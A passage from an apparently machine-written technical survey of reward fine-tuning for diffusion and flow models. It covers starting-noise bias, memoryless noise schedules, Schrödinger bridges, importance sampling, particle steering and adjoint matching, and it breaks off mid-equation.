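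The path penalty is too large for this change in the output. Shifting the output mean by m incurs a penalty of ½m² nats if we compare finished outputs, but ½m²/(1 − ρ²) nats if we compare paths from a fixed start. In this example a developer could compensate by lowering β to 1 − ρ², but that fails for other rewards. Suppose ρ² is 0.8 and the reward is −1.5(x − y)², which favours outputs near some value y. The tilted distribution has mean 0.75y and variance 0.25, whereas the controlled output has mean 0.375y and variance 0.44. Lowering β to 0.2 corrects the mean but reduces the variance to 0.10. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) derives the bias in closed form for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. In that case, the mean shifts too little and the variance is too large in every direction of the data, unless the output is independent of the starting noise.

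The bias can also weaken a safety penalty. In the earlier example of a harmful output with a 10-point penalty, the tilted distribution at β = 1 cuts the rate of harm from once in a thousand tries to about once in 22 million. Now suppose that about one start in a thousand leads to the harmful output 99.9% of the time, and the others never do. Steering from fixed starts then reduces the harm only to about once in 23,000 tries, because escaping from a bad start takes a large control effort and the bad starts remain as common as before.

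### Learning a new starting distribution

One remedy is to let training change the starting distribution as well. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, optimise the control and the starting distribution ν together. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, gives the idea a rigorous treatment. The full path divergence splits into two terms:

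KL(steered paths || base paths) = KL(ν || Gaussian) + E[ ½ ∫ |u|² dt ].

The problem therefore separates into two steps. First solve the ordinary control problem from each start x_0, which gives the best penalised result −βV(x_0, 0). Then choose ν to maximise the average of that result minus β KL(ν || Gaussian). The second step has the same form as the original problem over finished outputs, with the starting noise in place of the output, so its solution is another tilt:

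ν*(x_0) ∝ Gaussian(x_0) exp( −V(x_0, 0) ).

This factor cancels the unwanted exp(V), so the output follows the tilted distribution exactly. In the Gaussian example with reward cx, the start moves to mean cρ, which raises the output mean by cρ². The control adds the remaining c(1 − ρ²), bringing the total shift to c. The start contributes ½c²ρ² nats of divergence and the control ½c²(1 − ρ²). Their sum, ½c², equals the divergence between the tilted and base output distributions, so steering adds no divergence beyond what the change in outputs requires. Uehara and colleagues prove more generally that, given a finished output, the optimal model reaches it by the same distribution of paths as the base model.

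Tang's proof requires Z to be finite and the control to satisfy technical conditions that make Girsanov's theorem valid. Tang also extends the method to other divergences, but warns that the optimal process may then not produce the corresponding fine-tuned distribution.

The new starting distribution is no longer a simple Gaussian, so drawing from it requires training another model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the work to the starting distribution, and that the method of Uehara and colleagues requires learning a value function and solving two control problems. Uehara and colleagues also restrict their method to models whose samplers add noise, which excludes flow models in their usual form.

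### Making the process forget its start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead keep the Gaussian start and change the noise level during fine-tuning. The base process is memoryless if X_0 and X_1 are independent under it. V(X_0, 0) is then the same for every start, so the controlled output follows the tilted distribution. In this case, the optimal ν in the method above would be the original Gaussian.

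Their main schedule is σ² = 2η, where η depends only on the mixing weights. For the linear mixture,

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

Under the memoryless schedule, the noise is infinite at the start, which erases the influence of X_0, and falls to zero as the sample nears completion. For diffusion models, this schedule matches the random sampler of the original denoising diffusion models (DDPM) in the limit of small steps. Developers now more often use samplers that add no noise, so they have to switch to the memoryless schedule for fine-tuning.

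Adding more noise to σ² = 2η keeps the process memoryless, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues characterise the whole family of memoryless schedules. They single out σ² = 2η in Theorem 1 because it lets the developer sample with any noise level after fine-tuning, including none.

The proof runs the process backwards. When σ² = 2η, the reverse of generation is a plain noising process that shrinks the sample and adds Gaussian noise at rates independent of the data. The same noising process therefore applies to outputs of the base model and to outputs of the tilted distribution. Write p*_t for the tilted distribution after noising to time t. Up to a constant, the desirability of a state x is the ratio p*_t(x)/p_t(x), and the optimal control is

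u* = σ ( ∇log p*_t − ∇log p_t ).

With a memoryless schedule, adding u*/σ to the base model's score gives the score of the noised tilted distribution, which is the same score a new diffusion model would learn from tilted data. The developer can use that score in a sampler with any noise level. With a non-memoryless schedule, the reverse process contains the base model's score, so the correction no longer has this simple form. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on such a schedule as locked to it when generating.

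The theorem thus restricts the noise used during fine-tuning, but not the choice of sampler afterwards. It assumes a perfectly trained base model, continuous time and the exact optimal control, and does not guarantee that training will find that control.

Noise also affects when the outcome becomes fixed during generation. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) connects the memoryless schedule to research on speciation, the stage of generation at which a sample becomes tied to one cluster of the data, and illustrates it with a mixture of Gaussians. In a noiseless sampler, the starting noise already determines the cluster, but on memoryless paths a later control can still change it.

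*Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) shows that the starting noise and the output stay independent under the optimal memoryless process, so a memoryless method can't learn a useful pairing between particular noise arrays and particular outputs. Schrödinger-bridge methods can remove the bias without requiring this independence.

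### What happens to the schedule in code

No computer can add infinite noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use 40 steps of size h = 0.025 and replace the schedule with

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t + h)/(t + h).

The offset in the denominator keeps the first step finite. The offset in the numerator adds slightly more noise in the last steps, where the exact schedule forces the control towards zero. The paper reports that this extra noise made fine-tuning substantially faster, though it acknowledges that the theory favours the exact schedule.

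With finite noise at the start, the process is no longer exactly memoryless, and *Are we really tilting?* proves that no such schedule recovers the exact tilt in its Gaussian setting. How much this matters depends on the data. If the data are normal with standard deviation s, the squared correlation between start and output is

ρ² = exp( −∫ σ(t)² / [ (1 − t)² + s²t² ] dt ).

For a linear reward, the controlled output shifts by a fraction 1 − ρ² of the intended amount. The table gives this fraction for infinitely small steps.

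| Noise during fine-tuning | Data with standard deviation 1 | Data with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 throughout | 79% | 15% |
| Memoryless schedule with offsets | 99.9% | 97% |
| Exact memoryless schedule | 100% | 100% |

The offsets do little damage here, but constant noise does a lot. Constant noise also affects directions unequally, with features that vary widely in the data, perhaps including overall brightness, moving far less than they should. No single value of β corrects both columns.

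Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested constant noise on an image model. The unsteered model, with its usual noiseless sampler, had an average reward of −0.92. The fine-tuned model reached 0.01 with σ = 1 for both training and sampling, and 0.88 with the memoryless schedule for both. They attribute this difference to the starting-value bias. The lower reward under constant noise fits the theory, but changing the noise also changes the step errors and the training signal, so the comparison does not isolate the bias.

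Step errors also affect the memoryless schedule. At 40 steps, the unsteered model's prompt-match score was 24.2 with memoryless noise and 28.3 without noise. Fine-tuning therefore uses as its base a process that is noticeably worse than the one people normally sample from, even though the two have the same marginals in theory.

### Generators with few steps or no noise

Distillation trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one, often in one to four steps. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) points out that such generators often lack the continuous-time process that control methods rely on. Computing the output divergence directly would require Jacobian determinants, which measure how the network stretches volume and usually take too much computation for images. Some methods add noise to the sampler to obtain path probabilities, but this changes the process the model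 was pretrained for.

Learning a starting distribution works well here. Let the frozen generator turn noise z into an output G(z), and tilt the noise by the reward of that output:

ν*(z) ∝ Gaussian(z) exp( r(G(z))/β ).

Passing this noise through G gives exactly the tilted distribution over outputs, because each output's probability changes by the same factor as the probability of the noise that produces it. This is the extreme case ρ = 1 of the learned start of Uehara and colleagues, in which the starting distribution alone produces the tilt. Eyring and colleagues add that the divergence between noise distributions is never smaller than the divergence between the resulting output distributions, so penalising the noise divergence also limits the output divergence.

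*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate flow model to produce the tilted noise. In four-step image generation, direct fine-tuning raised the target rewards but severely reduced image diversity and a separate measure of quality. Learned noise also raised the rewards, and it preserved diversity and quality better. The method targets the tilted distribution, but its training loss replaces the KL penalty with a squared difference between velocities and uses a heuristic estimate of probability ratios, so even perfect training may not reach that distribution exactly.

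Eyring and colleagues use a simpler approximation. Their network adds a correction f(z) to each noise array z, and they replace the divergence with the average of ½|f(z)|². The approximation requires f to change slowly with z. If f's greatest rate of change, its Lipschitz constant, is L < 1, the error is at most d(−log(1 − L) − L) nats, where d is the number of entries in the noise array. For 16,384 entries, the bound is 88 nats at L = 0.1 and 0.8 nats at L = 0.01.

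When f changes quickly, the approximation can reduce diversity. Suppose G leaves a single standard normal number unchanged, and take the earlier reward −1.5(x − y)² with β = 1. The squared penalty minus the reward is smallest when each start x_0 moves to (x_0 + 3y)/4. This gives the correct mean, 0.75y, but a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.25, because the simplified loss omits the part of the divergence that penalises squeezing many starts together.

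In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) adjust the velocity of a noiseless flow model, dX = (v + u) dt, and penalise the size of u. They acknowledge that this does not generate the tilted distribution, which they consider too restrictive a goal for fine-tuning image models. Their method avoids the very large noise at the start of memoryless sampling, and they report much faster convergence. By computing the training signal only for the last steps, they also cut the time per update on FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with 4 billion parameters, from 345 to 32 seconds.

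The distribution they target depends on the base model's velocity field as well as on p, r and β. In the Gaussian setting with reward cx and penalty ½∫|u|² dt, their objective shifts the output by 1.57c when the data have standard deviation 1, whereas the tilt would shift it by c. When the standard deviation is 10, the shifts are 15.7c and 100c, respectively. Their penalty is not a KL divergence, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the model has stayed within a given number of nats of the base model.

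## Schrödinger bridges and prescribed output distributions

A developer who steers with a reward and a penalty has to accept whatever output distribution the two produce together. The developer can instead prescribe the output distribution and look for the way to reach it with the least control effort. Erwin Schrödinger posed this problem in 1931 for diffusing particles. Suppose an observer records a cloud of particles at two times, and the second cloud is not the one that diffusion would normally produce. Schrödinger asked how the particles most probably moved in between. The answer is a random process now called a Schrödinger bridge.

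### Fixing both ends

Let R be a reference process, which follows the same equation as the base model in earlier sections. Let μ_0 be the prescribed distribution of starting points and μ_1 the prescribed distribution of outputs. The bridge problem is to

minimise E[ ½ ∫ |u|² dt ] subject to X_0 ~ μ_0 and X_1 ~ μ_1.

The average effort is again the KL divergence from R over whole paths, but the problem has no reward and no β. A terminal reward is a soft constraint, since the controller can accept less reward to reduce effort. In a bridge, the output distribution must match μ_1 exactly, however much effort that takes, so the constraint is hard. Sometimes no finite effort is enough. For example, a noiseless sampler has no bridge to any output distribution except its own.

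Once we know where a path starts and ends, changing its route would only add to the divergence. The bridge therefore keeps the reference's own routes and changes only which starts go with which outputs:

P(x_0, x_1) = φ̂_0(x_0) R(x_1|x_0) φ_1(x_1).

The two unknown functions are the Schrödinger potentials, and each extends to all times through a linear equation:

−∂φ/∂t = b·∇φ + ½σ²∇²φ (backward from the end)

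∂φ̂/∂t = −∇·(bφ̂) + ½σ²∇²φ̂ (forward from the start).

The first is the equation for the desirability, and the optimal control is again σᵀ∇ log φ. The second describes how a density spreads under the reference process. The product φφ̂ is the bridge's density at each time, so φ_0φ̂_0 = μ_0 and φ_1φ̂_1 = μ_1. With a reward, we know φ_1 = exp(r/β) and solve only the first equation, but here we know only the products at the two ends, so we have to solve both equations together.

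Sinkhorn's algorithm does this by alternating between the two ends. It starts with a guess for φ̂_0, propagates it forward to get φ̂_1, and sets φ_1 = μ_1/φ̂_1. It then propagates φ_1 backward to get φ_0, sets φ̂_0 = μ_0/φ_0, and repeats. Each update restores the match to the prescribed distribution at one end but slightly disturbs the match at the other.

The reference process starts at A or B with equal probability. It reaches a good output 80% of the time from A and 20% of the time from B, so half of all outputs are good. We want 80% of outputs to be good without changing the starting probabilities.

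| | Good outputs from A | Good outputs from B | Good outputs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference process | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| After 1 round | 94.1% | 50.0% | 72.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 96.1% | 60.8% | 78.5% |
| After 3 rounds | 96.5% | 63.0% | 79.7% |
| Exact bridge | 96.5% | 63.5% | 80.0% |

The first round gives the same result as ordinary steering with β = 1 and a reward of log 4 for good outputs. That reward would produce exactly 80% good outputs if we could tilt the output distribution directly, but with fixed starts it reaches only 72%. Later rounds remove this bias.

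On a finite graph, the whole scheme can run without training a neural network. Balsubramani (2026), in *Cost-augmented Schrödinger bridges on graphs are exactly solvable*, considers a process that jumps between nodes and accumulates cost at a rate f that depends on the node. Multiplying the probability of each reference path by exp(−∫f dt) absorbs the cost into the reference process, leaving an ordinary bridge problem. Each Sinkhorn step then applies a matrix exponential to a vector. On road networks of up to 2.07 million intersections, with 40 starting points and 40 destinations, the solutions matched both prescribed distributions to within 3 × 10⁻¹³ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

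Near the solution, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the two-start example, this factor is 0.17, the squared correlation between start and output under the bridge. Convergence is slow when the start nearly determines the output, and we know the factor only after solving the problem. Balsubramani also notes that the method fails if the cost depends on how crowded a node is, because the reference process would then depend on the solution.

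The set of possible texts is far too large for such a computation, but a language model answering one prompt has only one starting point, so φ̂_1 is proportional to p and a single round gives φ_1 = μ_1/p. A hard constraint on the distribution of the model's answers is therefore equivalent to the reward β log(μ_1(x)/p(x)). Using this reward requires the probability of each answer under the target distribution.

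### A terminal cost that depends on the solution

Since φ_1 plays the role of exp(−g), any bridge is also a control problem with the terminal cost

g(x) = −log φ_1(x) = log( φ̂_1(x)/μ_1(x) ).

In the two-start example, the bridge acts as though a good output had a reward of 1.94 instead of log 4 (about 1.39). In the previous section's Gaussian example with ρ = 0.9, the linear reward would have to be 5.3 times as large. A memoryless reference needs no such adjustment, because φ̂_1 is then proportional to the reference's own output distribution.

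In all other cases the cost contains φ̂_1, which depends on the bridge we are trying to find. Training methods that use gradients need only the gradient of its logarithm, and this has a simple form:

∇ log φ̂_1(x) = E[ ∇_x log R(x|X_0) | X_1 = x ], averaged under the bridge.

If the reference is Brownian motion with noise ε, the quantity inside the average is (X_0 − x)/ε², a vector pointing from the output x back to its start X_0. A network can learn the average by regression on pairs of starts and outputs, but the pairs must come from the solved bridge, so the control and the terminal cost have to be learned together.

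### Fine-tuning a trained bridge

Kholkin, Burnaev and Korotin (2026), in *Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching*, apply this to image translation. Their pretrained bridge turns photographs of men into photographs of women, and the developer wants the outputs to score well on a further reward. The remedies of the previous section don't suit this task, because the developer can't replace the user's photograph with a more promising one, and a memoryless process would produce an image unrelated to the input. The aim is therefore a bridge from the same inputs to the tilted distribution p*, where p is the pretrained bridge's output distribution.

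They first show that the pretrained bridge can replace the original process as the reference. The log-ratio of path probabilities between the two is a function of the start plus a function of the output. When both end distributions are fixed, the average of each function is a constant, so the change of reference does not affect which process is best. Training can then learn a correction to the existing drift. Relative to the pretrained bridge, the terminal cost is

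log φ̂_1^new(x) − log φ̂_1^old(x) − r(x)/β + constant.

The density p cancels, so the method needs no further samples from the original target. The pretrained network already estimates the gradient of log φ̂_1^old.

Training alternates between two updates. The controller update holds the estimated gradient of the terminal cost fixed, simulates paths from the current model, carries that gradient back along each path and fits the control to the result. The corrector update then simulates new pairs of inputs and outputs and refits the gradient of log φ̂_1^new to the arrows described above. The new and old potentials start out equal and cancel, so the first controller update is ordinary fine-tuning from a fixed start, with its usual bias, which later stages correct. If the updates were exact, the method would pass through the rows of the two-start table one by one.

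Kholkin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the target bridge to the trained process tends to zero. They also show that the output errors, KL(p* || output), sum over all stages to at most the pretrained model's initial divergence from the target bridge. The theorem assumes a reward that is differentiable and bounded above, and end distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Images with bounded pixel values and a smooth reward network can plausibly meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the pretrained bridge is exact and that every update reaches its exact minimum. No large network satisfies these two assumptions, and Kholkin and colleagues acknowledge that they may fail in practice. In the image experiments, each update was 1,000 gradient steps and training stopped after five stages. Errors in the end distributions also carry over into the bridge.

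In the only test with a known answer, the task is to change the weights of four Gaussian clusters from 25% each to 0, 20, 20 and 60%. The pretrained bridge is 0.354 from this target in total variation. Twenty stages of training reduce the distance to 0.117. The best competing method, which pushes each sample along the reward gradient during generation, reaches 0.234. The tilted bridge is still far from exact, even in two dimensions.

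The first image test turned coloured handwritten 2s into 3s, with rewards for red ink, thin strokes or thick strokes. The method changed the rewarded feature and largely kept the others. In a longer run with the thick-stroke reward, the hue stayed within about 13 to 16 degrees of the input's, and most of the gain in reward came in the first few stages. Freezing the corrector noticeably slowed learning on the red-ink reward, as the theory predicts.

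The second test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. One network, ImageReward, supplied the training reward, and another, PickScore, scored the results. The table gives averages over 1,024 photographs.

| Requested change | Training reward, before and after | PickScore, before and after | PickScore with strongest reward-gradient guidance | Naturalness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
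| Toothy smile | −1.23, 0.14 | 17.61, 18.23 | 17.47 | 0.595, 0.660 |
| Heavy makeup | −1.41, 0.91 | 17.38, 18.04 | 17.62 | 0.595, 0.351 |
| Elderly woman | −1.50, −0.02 | 18.16, 18.82 | 18.33 | 0.595, 0.634 |

Strong guidance reached a higher training reward for makeup (1.52) and age (0.22), but it produced visible artefacts and a lower PickScore, which suggests it exploited flaws in the reward network. The tilted bridge generates an image in about 1.5 seconds, as fast as the pretrained bridge, while guidance takes 7.1 seconds.

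None of these scores measures the distance to p*. The CelebA runs used β = 1/30 with a reward scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so scoring one standard deviation higher multiplies an image's odds by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. The exact tilted distribution would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring faces the base model can produce. The moderate gains in the table suggest that training stopped well short of that target, which may have made the images better.

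### Softening the end constraint

A hard constraint fails when the target is a finite set of data samples taken literally as a distribution. Such a distribution puts all its mass on isolated points, so its KL divergence from any process with a smooth output density is infinite and no bridge to it exists. *Schrödinger bridge for generative AI* (Ma, Tan and Xu, 2025) replaces the constraint with a penalty k G(q), where G measures how far the output distribution q is from μ_1. This penalty depends on the whole output distribution, whereas an ordinary reward scores each output separately.

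If G is KL(q || μ_1) and the process starts from a single point, the best output distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)^{1/(k+1)} μ_1(x)^{k/(k+1)}.

This is the tilted distribution for the reward log(μ_1/p) with β = 1 + 1/k, so the soft bridge is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning with that reward. As k grows, β falls toward 1 and the output distribution approaches μ_1. Suppose a harmful output has probability one in a thousand under the base model and one in a million under the target. Its probability under the optimum is about one in 32,000 at k = 1 and one in 500,000 at k = 9.

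For more general penalties and a single starting point, Ma and colleagues prove that the gap between the soft and hard controls, added up over time, is at most C/k. They extend the result to random starts under further conditions. The constant C does not depend on k, but they give no numerical value for it, so a developer can't use the bound to choose k. The theorem also requires the ratio μ_1/p to stay between two positive constants. The ratio is zero wherever the target excludes outputs that the base model can produce, so the theorem does not cover a target with no harmful outputs.

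They also suggest fine-tuning towards a target proportional to exp(r(x)), which, unlike the tilted distribution, leaves out p. With the KL penalty and k = 1, the result is proportional to √p(x) exp(r(x)/2). In the three-output example from the first section, this gives the rare output C a probability of 21%, compared with 12% under the tilt at β = 1. The difference could be serious for images, since most arrays of pixels are meaningless noise to which a reward network may give arbitrary scores.

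### The bridge inside ordinary fine-tuning

Developers who never mention bridges may still be paying for one. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, consider fine-tuning from a fixed distribution of starts with a KL penalty on paths. The reward depends only on the output, so the maximisation splits into two steps: choose an output distribution q, then find the cheapest process that ends in it. That process is a Schrödinger bridge. The developer is therefore maximising

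E_q[r(x)] − β B(q),

where B(q) is the path divergence of the cheapest bridge from the given starts to q. The intended penalty was β KL(q || p), which is never larger.

In the two-start example, the penalty for raising good outputs to 80% is 0.284 nats as a bridge but only 0.193 nats as a change in the output distribution. With the higher bridge penalties, the best trade-off is 72% good outputs. The starting-noise bias of the previous section therefore results from exact optimisation with a different penalty from the one the developer had in mind.

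Mammadov and colleagues also show that as the noise vanishes, the rescaled bridge cost becomes a transport cost, the same squared change in velocity that Guo and colleagues penalise in noiseless flow models. The best policy then moves each starting point separately to the output with the best balance of reward and cost. Mammadov and colleagues propose this transport cost as a penalty for fast, noiseless generators, and report matching the reward of earlier methods with up to 280 times less computation. But they point out that it may not preserve the base model's relative frequencies among outputs with equal reward, as the tilted distribution does. For example, if the reward does not depend on the sex of the person in a portrait, transport may still change the proportions of men and women among portraits with the same score.

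### Who can supply the target

A bridge guarantees an output distribution only if someone can specify that distribution, through either samples or a density known up to a constant. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) describes three applications: translating between kinds of data, modelling how populations of cells change, and sampling the states of physical systems. In image translation, both collections of images already exist. For cells, biologists can sample a population before and after a treatment. For a molecule in equilibrium, the density is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), so a program can calculate its score without samples.

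Some alignment aims also specify how often different outputs should appear. For example, a developer may want an image model to show men and women equally often when a user asks for a picture of a doctor. A Schrödinger bridge or a suitable reward can enforce this.

Acceptable conduct is harder to specify as a target distribution because nobody can write down its density. A company can collect good answers, but it would need a separate distribution for each prompt, and most prompts are new. Samples also provide little information about rare outputs. If a target gives some dangerous answer a probability of one in ten million, a million samples will not include it about 90% of the time, so one can hardly tell from the data whether the target excludes the answer.

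Acceptability is also mainly a rule about which answers are allowed, and many distributions satisfy it. One natural choice is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable answers. Building it requires a classifier that recognises those answers, which is in effect the minus-infinity reward of the first section. The tilted bridge likewise takes its target from a reward. In both cases the bridge can produce the distribution that the reward implies, but any mistake in the reward becomes part of the target.

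Even a correct target may give the wrong kind of guarantee, because the bridge constrains only the overall distribution of outputs. In the two-start example, exactly 20% of outputs are bad, as prescribed, but the rate is 3.5% from A and 36.5% from B. If A and B were two users' requests, the second user would get a bad answer more than a third of the time. A developer can prevent this by setting a separate target for each request, but that again requires a distribution of acceptable answers to every prompt.

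## How the optimal control is estimated

The optimal control σᵀ∇ log ψ depends on the desirability ψ, which is an average over the base model's completions. A program can't list every way to finish a text or an image, so it has to estimate the average from samples. The completions that contribute most are often so rare that the samples miss them.

### Weighting samples from the base model

The most direct estimate is importance sampling. Draw outputs x_1, …, x_n from the base model, give each the weight w_i = exp(r(x_i)/β), and use weighted averages in place of averages over the tilted distribution:

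E_{p*}[f(x)] ≈ Σ w_i f(x_i) / Σ w_i.

The mean weight estimates Z or, if all the samples complete the same partial output, its desirability.

The estimate is correct in the limit of many samples, but a few of them can carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², measures this. It equals n when the weights are equal and 1 when one sample has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how unevenly the target reweights the samples. For large n, the effective fraction of samples is

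E_p[w]² / E_p[w²].

Suppose r/β is normally distributed under the base model, with mean m and variance s². Then E_p[w] = exp(m + s²/2) and E_p[w²] = exp(2m + 2s²), so the effective fraction is exp(−s²). It is 37% at s² = 1 and about 5 in 100,000 at s² = 10. Halving β quadruples s². If the reward is a sum of many independent features of the output, s² grows with the number of features and the effective fraction shrinks exponentially.

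Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a more general rule. They prove that about

exp( KL(p* || p) )

samples are both necessary and sufficient, provided that log(p*(x)/p(x)) stays close to its mean under p*. The exponent is the same divergence that β multiplies in the fine-tuning objective. In the normal example it equals s²/2, so the rule gives 148 samples at s² = 10. The effective fraction suggests 22,000 samples for each effective one. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that calculations based on variance, like this one, often demand far too many samples. However, the log-ratio in this example has a standard deviation of 3.2, so their rule fixes the number only to within a factor of 20 or so either way.

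In their coin-flip example, fair flips are reweighted to imitate 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. This takes about 480,000 sequences by their rule and 4.9 billion by the variance calculation. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of flips. In the face-translation experiment of the previous section, β was 1/30 and the reward had a standard deviation of 1. If those rewards were normally distributed, the divergence would be 450 nats, and their rule would require about e⁴⁵⁰ samples, more than any computer could draw.

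Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with far too few samples, the estimate of Z is almost certainly too low, and the sample almost certainly consists of outputs that p* rarely produces. The error is hard to notice because the weights may look reasonably even when the outputs with the largest weights are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore warn against using the sample variance to judge whether the estimate has converged.

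A rare event needs a separate rule because its estimated probability must have a small relative error. For an event A, the required number of samples from the base model p is about exp(KL(p*_A || p)), where p*_A is the tilted distribution p* restricted to A. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this rule into a single necessary and sufficient condition. In the earlier example with a 10-point penalty for harmful output, the base model produces harm once in a thousand tries and the tilted distribution once in 22 million. The rule gives about 1,000 samples, so several thousand base outputs can measure a rate that would take tens of millions of draws from p*. This estimate applies only to the exact tilted distribution, and a trained network may produce harm at a different rate.

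### Particle methods

Particle methods apply the weights during generation instead of at the end. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, sequential Monte Carlo, which generates K partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each checkpoint, the algorithm weights the particles and draws K new ones from them in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate high-weight particles and drop low-weight ones. The base model then extends each copy independently. The method needs no training, only the base model, the reward and a way to value partial outputs.

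The ideal weight for a step is ψ(new state)/ψ(old state). The product of these ratios along a path is exp(r(x)/β) divided by the desirability of the starting state. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows that with exact desirabilities, the weighted texts have the correct distribution at every intermediate length. In the earlier two-step tree, resampling turns nine texts starting with A and one starting with B into about seven and three, as the optimal policy requires. However, if the base model generates only ten texts, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and resampling can't add one because it only copies existing texts.

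The choice of weights matters when the values are estimates. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) compares several choices for steering the protein generator RFdiffusion. Only weights based on the difference in estimated reward between checkpoints give the exact decomposition, because the intermediate estimates cancel. Multiplying by the full estimated reward at every checkpoint counts the reward many times and makes the target distribution much sharper. But with difference-based weights, a particle that reaches the maximum reward early can't improve, so it receives low weights from then on, as *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. That paper also resamples only at intervals, since one denoising step barely changes an image. Computation grows linearly with the number of particles and reward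 evaluations.

For images, most particle methods estimate the value of a noisy state by using the reward network to score a single predicted image. This prediction is the average of all finished images consistent with that state, which the denoising network already provides through Tweedie's formula. Early in generation, the average is blurry and does not resemble any finished image.

A Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Suppose the completions of a state have mean m and variance v, the reward is −½c(x − y)² and β = 1. The exact log-desirability is

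log ψ = −c(m − y)² / (2(1 + cv)) + constant,

whereas scoring the average gives −½c(m − y)². A control computed from the average is 1 + cv times too strong. With the earlier reward −1.5(x − y)² and v = 1, it is four times too strong. The error disappears as the image becomes clear, and it never arises in this example if the reward is linear.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAILMIX, which finishes a copy of each particle in a few coarse steps and scores the resulting image instead of the blurred average. The developer sets a target mean reward instead of β, and the program finds the weakest tilt that reaches it. The table compares methods on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Best-of-N generates N images and keeps the one with the highest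 reward.

| Method | GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval, Stable Diffusion XL | Network evaluations | Reward evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 45.3 | 54.0 | 200 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 800 | 4 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 53.0 | 61.4 | 800 | 24 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 56.3 | 69.4 | 928 | 12 |
| Best-of-8 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 1,600 | 8 |

With the same number of network evaluations, ordinary particle steering did slightly worse here than picking the best of four finished images. Previews made resampling worthwhile. With 16 particles, TRAILMIX roughly matched what the other two methods reached with 64, but with two particles it did worse than both. It returns only the highest-scoring image, so its outputs are not draws from the tilted distribution.

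Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, attribute poor coverage to the starting noise. The reward's push on each particle is proportional to σ², which vanishes near the end of generation, so particles that start in a bad region may never leave it. They therefore devote computation to choosing the starting noise, sampling approximately from the tilted starting distribution that Uehara and colleagues derived. They use a random-walk sampler designed for very high dimensions (65,536 for the image model FLUX). This gave higher rewards than ordinary particle steering in tasks on layout, object counts and aesthetics.

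### Learned value functions

A program can avoid scoring a blurred average by simulating many completions of each noisy state, but this means running extra simulations at every step of the main one. With 50 steps and 16 completions per step, generating one image takes about 20,000 network evaluations. The weights on the completions can also collapse, as before.

A developer can do most of that computation once, in advance, by training a value network. The training data are partial outputs paired with the rewards of their completions, and the network is trained to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Evaluating a state then takes one pass through the network. If the network predicts exp(r/β), the function with the smallest expected error is ψ, but the training targets may differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few of them dominate the loss. Predicting r itself is more stable, but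 the best prediction is then the mean reward, as in controlled decoding.

In the Gaussian example, the mean reward is −½c((m − y)² + v), which has the same gradient with respect to m as the reward of the average image. A perfectly trained network of this kind would therefore still produce a control four times too strong at v = 1, although it avoids scoring blurred images.

### Differentiating through the sampler

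If the reward is differentiable, training can use its gradient directly. With the random noise fixed, the finished image is a differentiable function of the network's parameters. DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues, maximises the average reward by backpropagating its gradient through every sampling step. Storing the whole calculation takes a lot of memory, so DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT has no KL penalty and does not target the tilted distribution. The developer keeps the model close to the base model by stopping training early.

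The adjoint method differentiates the full control objective, including the effort term. For one simulated path, the adjoint a(t) is the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the state at time t, with the later noise held fixed. It starts at the end as a(1) = ∇g(X_1), and a program computes it backward by

da/dt = −[ (∇(b + σu))ᵀ a + ∇(½|u|²) ].

The program can either store the simulation and differentiate it or solve this equation numerically. Both approaches handle high-dimensional states, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that many researchers have found them unstable in practice.

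### Adjoint matching

Regression tends to be more stable, but it needs a target. One earlier method fits the control to an estimate of u* and uses importance weights to correct for sampling from the wrong process. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues consider this method impractical for generative models because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension.

Adjoint matching, their alternative, uses no weights. Let J(u; x, t) be the expected remaining cost when the model continues with its current control u. The optimal control is the only one that satisfies

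u(x, t) = −σᵀ∇J(u; x, t),

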